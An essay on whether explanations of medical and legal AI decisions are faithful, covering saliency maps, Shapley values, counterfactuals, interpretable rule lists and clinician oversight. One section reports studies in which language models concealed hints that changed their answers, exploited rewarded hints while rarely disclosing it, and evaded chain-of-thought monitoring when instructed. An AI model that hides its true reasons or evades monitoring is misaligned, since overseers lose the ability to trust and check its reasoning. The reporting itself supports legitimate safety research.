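In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, but Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same after that, they could not have shown how the scans related to the correct diagnoses.

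People had trusted these methods partly because the maps looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. People would expect roughly the outline of the bird to matter, so such a map seems right even if it has nothing to do with the network. With two other methods, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, although the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the answer.

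*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that the randomisation test's results depend on the task. If an image contains only one object, maps for a good network and a random one may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper instead used images with two objects and trained one network to identify the first and another to identify the second. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the network's answer, so the 2018 result is weaker evidence against that method than it first appeared. Passing the test also doesn't show that a map is right, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), and it remains a reasonable minimum requirement.

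Another approach is to compare heat maps with experts' judgement. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 test of seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, covering ten common conditions. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease, according to Harvard Catalyst. Low resolution is one suspected cause. The Decoder reports that the methods produced maps of 14 by 14 squares and stretched them over X-rays of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each square covers about 20,000 pixels, an area that may be far larger than the abnormality.

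This comparison measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a map highlights the wrong part of the lung, the method may have misrepresented the network, or the network may have relied on that part. Either is a problem for a doctor who wants to use the map to check a diagnosis. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's leaders, concluded that such maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

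In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue against relying on explanations in health care because current methods can fail in ways that mislead doctors about individual patients. They would rather test models thoroughly, both where developers built them and elsewhere, and they caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

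Even a faithful heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the network's output, not what the network detected there. If it highlights the lower left lung, the network may have detected a shadow typical of pneumonia, or a tube that a doctor had already inserted. The radiologist is likely to assume that the network detected the same thing she did.

### Shapley values

A common way to explain a prediction from patient records, which consist of named facts instead of pixels, is to give each fact a share of the credit. SHAP, a method of this kind, is based on a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are facts about the patient, and the winnings are the difference between the patient's predicted risk and a baseline. SHAP is among the most widely used methods in medical AI, according to *From Trust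 in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*.

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ facts, and let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when it uses only the facts in $S$. The Shapley value of fact $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square brackets contain the change in the prediction when fact $i$ is added to the facts in $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum an average of this change over every order in which the facts could be added.

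Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a pneumonia patient who is neither old nor asthmatic. It predicts 14% for one who is only old, 6% for one who is only asthmatic, and 8% for one who is both. For a patient who is both, there are two possible orders:

| Order | Effect of age | Effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10% to 14%: +4 | 14% to 8%: −6 |
| Asthma first | 6% to 8%: +2 | 10% to 6%: −4 |
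| Average | **+3** | **−5** |

The two averages add up to −2 percentage points, the difference between the baseline of 10% and the patient's 8%. Shapley values always add up in this way, so they avoid the double counting that came from resetting the woman's age and lactate one at a time.

The Shapley values hide some of what the model does. Age alone adds 4 points and asthma alone subtracts 4, so if the two effects were independent, the patient's predicted risk would be 10%. The model subtracts another 2 points when they occur together, and the Shapley rule assigns half of this to each. A doctor who sees only +3 for age and −5 for asthma can't tell that the combination matters.

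The values also depend on the baseline. An asthma clinic might compare the patient with younger people who also have asthma. The baseline is then 6%, age contributes +2 and asthma contributes nothing, because everyone in the comparison has it. Asthma is no longer the most important fact, although the model and the patient are the same. SHAP's baseline is usually the average prediction over a set of patients that somebody has to choose.

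Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of facts grows. Twenty facts have over a million subsets, so for larger records the software generally has to estimate.

Even exact values that describe the model correctly can be medically misleading. The −5 for asthma is faithful because the model lowers its prediction by an average of 5 points for asthma. But if the pattern comes from the care that asthma patients received, as in the original pneumonia project, a doctor who took the −5 as a fact about the disease might send the patient home. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* gives an example of shortcut learning in which a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays had learned to recognise the signature of an emergency-room machine. A faithful explanation would attribute the network's prediction to that signature, but the patient's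 lungs might still be healthy.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. To make one, the hospital chooses an alternative outcome, here a score of at least 0.5, and searches for a small change that produces it. For the woman to reach that score, the sum of $a$ and $l$ must fall by half a unit. Her lactate could have been half a unit lower, or she could have been five years younger. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that this kind of explanation might suit doctors particularly well, because it resembles human reasoning and so is easier for them to agree or disagree with.

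Counterfactuals are unusually easy to test, since anyone with access to the network can enter the changed record and see whether the output changes. They also partly answer an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) quotes her as saying that post hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that fully matched the model would be the model, making the original unnecessary. That is a good argument against a simple model meant to imitate the whole network. It doesn't apply to the claim that the woman would have scored 0.5 with slightly less lactate, because that claim is exactly true and applies only to her.

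Counterfactuals can leave out relevant factors. A hospital that wanted to avoid a complaint about age discrimination could truthfully tell the woman about her lactate without mentioning her age. With images, the smallest change that alters a network's output may be scattered across pixels and too faint for a radiologist to see, which would make the counterfactual faithful to the network but useless to the radiologist.

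Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations by arguing that science also learns from idealised models that are not literally true. They add that such explanations can improve doctors' decisions, but this concerns their effect on users, not their faithfulness to the network. The comparison with science is reasonable as long as users know roughly how wrong the approximation might be. Scientists usually have some idea of when an idealised model breaks down, but a doctor looking at a heat map or SHAP values rarely knows whether the approximation holds for a particular patient.

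### A language model's own reasoning

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which seems to avoid the problem of interpreting colours and numbers. A model may explain an answer after giving it. Developers also train "reasoning models" to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each piece of text the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so these steps can influence the answer. But the network carries out a vast calculation for each piece, and most of that calculation never appears in words.

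Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a model's explanations of its own answers are faithful. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it has no record of its internal calculation to consult, and it produces the explanation by the same process as any other text. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. And models tend to agree with their users, so they may give the reasons a user expects.

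The best-known test uses hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. A medical equivalent would be a referral letter that suggests appendicitis. If the letter changes the model's diagnosis but the reasoning discusses only the blood results, a doctor might mistake the diagnosis for an independent second opinion.

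Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and that DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. In a related experiment, models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

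Young repeated the main test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and differences in training predicted the rate better than size did, so low disclosure is not inevitable. Disclosure also depended on the type of hint. Across all the models, it was only 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggested answer, the type most like the referral letter.

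A keyword count suggested that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, a patient or defendant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

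These percentages are imprecise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, because it isn't always clear what counts as acknowledging a hint. The models were also answering exam questions rather than deciding real medical or legal cases. An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful. If it shows that a model has confused two patients, a doctor can correct the mistake. But she can't conclude that a bad reason played no part just because the text doesn't mention it.

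The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model hides its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their chains of thought.

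Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" processing, in which a network passes its internal results through the same layers several times, allowing more of the work to happen without any text. Some outside experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

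### Looking inside the network

Because a model's written explanation of its calculation may be inaccurate, researchers can try to study the calculation directly. They record the activity of a network's units on many inputs, look for a pattern that correlates with a concept, and then strengthen or suppress the pattern to see whether the output changes.

This work has shown that at least some of what goes on inside a network corresponds to ideas people can use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes methods that change particular facts stored in a model, or steer its behaviour, without retraining the whole network. Another project found concepts inside a chess program that were new to human players and could be taught to them. Anthropic has analysed Claude's internal activity as part of a safety audit.

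Explaining one decision is harder. In the hospital's tiny network, the only internal unit is $h$. A researcher who noticed that it is active in elderly patients with high lactate might label it "frailty". Setting $h$ to zero raises the woman's score to 0.6, which confirms that the unit affects her score. But a man of 50 with five units of excess lactate also activates it, and he may be fit apart from a severe infection, so the label is still a guess about what the unit represents. A large network has many such patterns of activity, and an explanation of one decision would have to cover all those that mattered for it.

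Most of the research also uses settings far simpler than a hospital or court. Many studies of language models examine how a model chooses the next word, whereas a diagnosis or a judgment may depend on thousands of words. Most methods require access to the model's weights, which the companies behind the most capable models generally keep private. The findings are seldom in terms that a professional can use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives the example of learning that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", when a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depended on clinically relevant features. A judge would need to know whether a defendant's dialect had affected the sentence.

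In one comparison, rewording a model's instructions or training it further often steered it better than methods based on its internal representations did. Research on models' internals may help developers find and fix faults, but it cannot yet give the woman with pneumonia a reliable account of her case.

### Building the reasons into the decision

An alternative is to design a system so that its stated reasons have to be the ones that produced the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents a system called VERDICT that tries to do this for clinical trials. A trial has rules about who can take part, such as a minimum age or a certain stage of cancer, and VERDICT decides whether a patient meets them:

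1. A language model translates the trial's rules into separate logical conditions.
2. It searches the patient's record for the facts that each condition needs. If a fact is missing, a written policy may supply a default. Otherwise the system marks the condition as unresolved.
3. A solver, a conventional program that checks logical and numerical conditions, works out whether the patient can satisfy all of them.
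4. A second solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.
5. A language model turns the results into prose for the doctor.

The language model handles the reading and writing, but the solver makes the decision. VERDICT can therefore list the facts it used, the assumptions it made and the changes that would matter. With GPT-4.1 as its language model, it judged 90.2% of 552 pairs of patients and trials correctly, compared with 87.9% for the best system that left the decision to the language model. In this test, giving checkable reasons did not reduce accuracy. However, the lead is small, and the answers counted as correct came from a panel of five GPT-5 judges.

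The paper also tested whether the reasons given by ordinary language-model systems were the real reasons for their decisions. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. The best system changed its decision in 65.0% of these cases and the worst in 26.6%, so a patient could resolve every stated reason and still be rejected.

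The test may be partly responsible for this failure. A doctor who checked a sample of the edited records considered only about 80% of the edits valid. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that language models can respond to trivial changes in wording, or rely on general knowledge instead of the text they are given, which makes any test based on edited inputs hard to interpret. These problems could explain some of the unchanged decisions, but probably not most of the worst system's 73%.

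VERDICT passes this test by design within its own logical representation, because the solver calculates which changes would reverse the decision. The guarantee doesn't cover the language model's translation into that representation. If the model misreads a kidney result, the solver will correctly apply the rules to the wrong number. In a second set of 363 pairs, VERDICT's answers differed from the official ones 59 times. Ten of these differences came from misread rules, and 31 from how it filled in missing information.

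One case shows both the value and the limits of faithful explanations. VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung as eligible for a trial. Its rationale made clear that only his age and sex were established, and listed twelve items for staff to confirm, including the clot itself. The doctor could therefore see how little evidence supported the decision.

A doctor who compared VERDICT's rationales with those of a rival system preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. In a comparison with a second system, the doctor preferred VERDICT's rationales in 11 cases and the other system's in three, and called two ties. These results reflect only one doctor's opinion, and the patient records were synthetic and shorter than real hospital notes.

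The method suits decisions that people can write down as explicit conditions, such as eligibility for a trial, and perhaps eligibility for a welfare benefit or whether a court deadline was met. It is much less suited to recognising a tumour or choosing between a two-year and a three-year prison sentence, because nobody can list the conditions that settle the answer. VERDICT could prove that the score of 0.4 for the woman with pneumonia was below the hospital's cut-off of 0.5, but it would have to take the score itself as given.

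## Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Hospitals and courts would not have to worry about unfaithful explanations if they used models that people could follow. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do so for high-stakes decisions. She thinks that post hoc explanations of a black box are bound to be wrong somewhere, and that black boxes are often no more accurate than models people can follow.

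She supports her first claim by arguing that a perfectly faithful imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so a simpler imitation must differ from it somewhere. If the imitation agrees with the black box on 90% of patients, it is wrong about the black box's output for the other 10%.

An imitation can also give the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in her data, so an imitation could match the model's outputs fairly well by using race. It would then attribute a black defendant's predicted rearrest to his race, although the model never uses race.

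There are good reasons to prefer an interpretable model if it is accurate enough. Rudin calls it a "myth" that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She reports that she has worked on many problems in health care, criminal justice and finance without finding a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box.

### A rule list that matches COMPAS

Her best-known example is a rival to COMPAS, the secret risk score that American courts use. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that included Rudin, wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules. They gave it the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, and asked it to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. This is one of the lists it found:

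1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

For example, a man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for rule 1 but meets rule 2, so the list predicts a new charge and the remaining rules don't matter. His lawyer can see that the prediction depends only on his age and record. If one of the offences belongs to another man with the same name, none of rules 1 to 3 applies and the prediction changes. The lawyer can also object that the prediction would change if the court waited until his next birthday.

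Lists like this one were right about 66.5% of the people in the test data, and COMPAS was right about 66.0%. Results varied by about two percentage points from one test sample to another, so the difference means nothing. The program looks for the list that minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + 0.005 \times \text{number of rules}$$

on the training records. It therefore adds a rule only if the rule removes at least half a percentage point of errors. It also proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total.

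A short list may even do better in daily use, because it leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, the rate Rudin uses as an illustration, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). If the form asks for only three facts, about 3% will.

The result is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS but a weaker one against deep learning. Rudin points out that COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and that people could probably understand its formula if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues also tested complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy, but they did not test a deep network.

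All these methods also predict rather badly. Since 46% of the people faced a new charge, predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. The methods may tie because the records contain little information about who will reoffend. Angelino and colleagues caution that their lists do not account for the consequences of different mistakes and cannot by themselves determine policy.

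### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin expects simple, accurate models to exist in many fields because data seldom single out one best model. When the program was trained on different parts of the Florida records, some of its lists had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences is therefore a bad risk on one list and a good risk on another, and the data give little reason to prefer either list.

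Researchers call the models that do almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $f^*$ is the best model, the set contains every $f$ for which

$$L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the additional error we are willing to accept. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argue from this set to simpler models:

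1. Chance affects outcomes such as rearrest, so many different models predict them about equally well and the Rashomon set is large.
2. Every complex model has a simpler model close to it.
3. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and everything close to it, it also contains a simpler model.
4. The more separate neighbourhoods of this kind fit into the set, the more simple models it contains.

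*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which this can be proved. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a practical check, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large.

The second step is plausible when the inputs are facts such as age and prior offences, because a few cut-offs can approximate most sensible ways of combining them. It is much less plausible for an X-ray, because no short list of rules about the brightness of single pixels would come close to the accuracy of a good network. Rudin notes that in practice, too, the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and speech than for tables of meaningful facts.

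Even where a simple model exists, finding it can take time and repeated trials. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Methods that explicitly search for short models took significantly longer to train. No method was consistently best on yes-or-no predictions, so a hospital would have to try several.

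### The measured cost on tables

Rudin could write in 2018 that algorithms usually performed similarly on tables of meaningful facts, but deep learning has improved since then. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 51 tables in *TabArena* and found that deep networks had caught up with the tree-based methods that used to lead. Networks pretrained on other data did best on small tables.

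*TabAbax* (2026) ranks 41 methods on 98 classification tasks. The top method, a pretrained network, won 81% of its comparisons with other methods, and the best linear model won 29%. But a win rate doesn't distinguish a lead of a hundredth of a point from a lead of ten points. Linear models were the only methods in the ranking that a person could readily follow. The ranking included no rule lists, and no additive models like the one that revealed the asthma pattern, which can fit curves that a linear model misses.

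Studies that include stronger interpretable models find smaller accuracy gaps. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model scored 0.900 on the measure used for the pneumonia network.

The paper argues that this is a reason to keep the black box and add explanations, because a predictor built from the explanations alone came close to the black box. That result is a good reply to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, since it measures how wrong they are on average. But an average doesn't help a doctor who needs to know whether the explanation for one patient is wrong.

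*XNNTab* (2025) reports results on seven tabular datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The best interpretable model ranged from 0.001 ahead of the best black box to 0.064 behind it, with a median deficit of 0.015. The gap would have looked much larger if logistic regression had been the only interpretable model tested, since on one dataset it scored 0.476 and the best black box scored 0.942. The paper's new method was the best interpretable model on six of the seven datasets, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons made to introduce a method can unintentionally favour it.

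The accuracy lost also depends on how easy the model must be to follow. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the graphs in additive models are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only simple, smooth shapes for pairs of facts, and on six tables it was nearly as accurate as the more complicated models.

Tests on fixed data may understate the value of an interpretable model, because people can use the model to improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. A hospital could do the same and then train a black box on the corrected data. Rudin's experience therefore supports building an interpretable model more than using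 one for the final decision.

### Images: comparison with stored examples

Rudin concedes that deep learning has large advantages on images and that interpretability is harder to define there. She proposes networks that work as bird-watchers do when they point to a bird's head or throat and compare it with that of a known species. During training, the network picks out parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each prototype and adds up the evidence for each species.

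*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares one network of this type to a "scoring sheet". For each prototype $k$, the network finds the part of the image that matches it best and records the strength of the match, $s_k$. The score for a diagnosis is then

$$\sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of prototype $k$ for that diagnosis and is never negative. Suppose an X-ray matches a prototype of shadowed lung at 0.8 and a prototype of fluid at 0.5, with weights of 3 and 2. The score for pneumonia is $2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4$, and the radiologist can look at both matches.

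Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, but gives no figures. According to *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), other researchers have split the final stage of a trained network into prototypes without making it less accurate.

The addition at the end is easy to follow, but a deep network still measures the resemblance between patches. The radiologist can see that two patches matched, but not whether they matched because both show pneumonia or because both came from the same X-ray machine.

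### Images: named concepts

Another design, the concept bottleneck model, works in two steps. For a photograph of a mole, a network first estimates whether concepts such as "irregular border" and "several colours" apply. A second, usually simpler, model then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates. A dermatologist who sees that the border is smooth can correct that estimate and rerun the second step.

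The concepts also limit accuracy, as *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains. If the list of concepts omits a sign that distinguishes melanoma from a harmless mole, the second step can't use that sign. Some developers add a side channel that gives the second step information other than the concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can understand.

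In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) built concept models that matched the accuracy of a black box on most of six image datasets and came within two percentage points on skin lesions. On two text tasks, sorting news articles by topic and labelling the role of sentences in medical abstracts, the gap was less than 0.2 points.

But the black box in this comparison was only a small classifier on top of a large network that Stammer and colleagues left unchanged, and the concept model used the same network. The results therefore don't show how the concept model would compare with the best available system for skin lesions. On that task, the concept model also needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its full accuracy, and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Checking hundreds of concepts would be a lot of work for a dermatologist.

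A concept model can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to its concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species and gave classifiers only the concepts that people had marked in each photograph, such as the colour of a wing. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70%.

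Some of the difference may come from poor labels, because only one person had marked each photograph. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted a network to small patches of the image, the accuracy obtainable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. In another type of concept model, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the concept scores. A score labelled "wing colour" may therefore contain clues to the species from elsewhere in the picture. If the "irregular border" score in a skin-cancer model also contained such clues, the dermatologist's correction would not have the effect she intended. If a model needs information other than its named concepts to match the accuracy of a less interpretable one, the match does not show that interpretability leaves accuracy unchanged.

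### Free text and open-ended diagnosis

The evidence that interpretable models lose little accuracy is thus strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as those used for bail decisions or a pneumonia risk score. It is weaker for scans, and weakest for the tasks in which language models have recently improved most. Labelling a sentence in a medical abstract means choosing from a short, fixed list, whereas MIRA, the system that outperformed doctors on simulated emergency cases, had to question the patient and choose the tests.

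Nobody can write down in advance every fact that might matter in such a conversation, so a hospital has no obvious table to apply a rule list to. It could use a language model to extract facts from the notes and an interpretable model to combine them, much as VERDICT does for clinical trials, but anything the language model missed would be lost. We can't infer from results on tabular data how many diagnoses would be missed this way.

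### A comparison for one task

A hospital could test whether interpretability reduces accuracy on a particular task by giving two teams the same data, time and budget, and asking one to build the best interpretable model it can and the other the best black box. Rudin complains that people sometimes judge interpretable models by a decision-tree method from 1984. A new interpretable model can also look good when it is compared with a poorly tuned black box.

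The doctors who would use the interpretable model should first show that they can follow it, for example by predicting its output for new patients and looking for faults that the researchers have planted. The hospital should then test both models on later patients, including some from hospitals that supplied no training data, and count the mistakes that matter most, such as missed cancers.

The test also has to be large enough. If two models give different yes-or-no answers for a share $q$ of patients, a test on $n$ patients measures the difference in their accuracy to within about

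$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{q/n}.$$

If two models disagree about 10% of patients, a test on 400 patients estimates the difference in their accuracy with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Such a test could easily find "no significant difference" when one model makes 20 more mistakes per thousand patients. With 10,000 patients, the margin falls to about 0.6 points. Researchers would still need a randomised trial to find out which model leads to better decisions, since doctors may follow one more readily than the other.

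Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies could try to evade this rule by pointing to a tiny advantage on a test they chose themselves. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see how many mistakes the black box is supposed to prevent, and decide whether that is worth giving up a model its doctors can understand.

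## Whether a human overseer can catch the machine's errors

A common compromise between trusting a machine and trusting a person is to have the machine give advice and explain it, and let a person decide. That person is supposed to follow good advice, notice bad advice and take responsibility for the result.

Suppose the bed network makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and a doctor reviews them all. She reverses 40 of the 100 mistakes, but she also reverses 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. The hospital now gets 895 decisions right, so its patients would have been slightly better off without her review. If the machine is right in a share $a$ of yes-or-no cases, and the doctor reverses a share $c$ of its mistakes and a share $w$ of its correct answers, the final accuracy is

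$$a(1-w) + (1-a)c.$$

This is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

When the machine is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct answer, and this rises to more than 99 times when the machine is right 99% of the time. Useful oversight therefore gets harder as machines improve, although there are also fewer mistakes to catch. An explanation makes her review more accurate if it raises $c$ without raising $w$, or lowers $w$ without lowering $c$. If it raises both, the rise in $c$ has to be more than $a/(1-a)$ times the rise in $w$, which is nine times for a machine that is right 90% of the time.

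### Biased advice with and without heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

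Each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map gave visible evidence of this bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which are a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia.

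Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Adding the reported changes to this baseline gives their accuracy with AI:

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the loss. Even in the most favourable case, the clinicians would have done better without AI. Jabbour thinks part of the problem is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A doctor who sees a highlighted rib may not realise that the model is using the patient's age.

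Half of the AI predictions in this experiment came from a biased model, a larger share than any hospital would knowingly accept. Without heat maps, the clinicians gained 2.9 points from the standard model and lost 11.3 from the biased one. On these figures, the AI would help overall if fewer than about one in five predictions came from the biased model.

Heat maps also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

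### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, the error rate was far higher than in real use, and no patient's care was at stake. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in a clinic.

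A missing warning can mislead people too. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, imagine a busy radiologist who misses a small tumour because the software flagged nothing and she signed off the mammogram quickly. Sánchez reports a study of ten British screening readers whose median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they read alone and 39% with its help. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but its results make it more plausible that German radiologists looked less carefully at scans tagged "normal".

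Conti and colleagues recommend explanations and training as remedies, but training does not seem to be enough. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model available. For half of them, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course may still have reduced the harm, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

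Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. In another experiment, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Replacing the AI with a senior colleague would still leave a risk that physicians follow the colleague's mistakes.

Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The same may have happened in the trial where GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who could use it. The researchers suggested that doctors had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they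 didn't test this. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones, so they need to know which outputs to doubt.

### The pair against the better of the two

A doctor using AI can outperform a doctor working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

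To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in average performance by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On this scale, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large difference. But they fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which of the two was better:

- When people were better alone, the pair beat both by 0.46.
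- When the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of it by 0.54.

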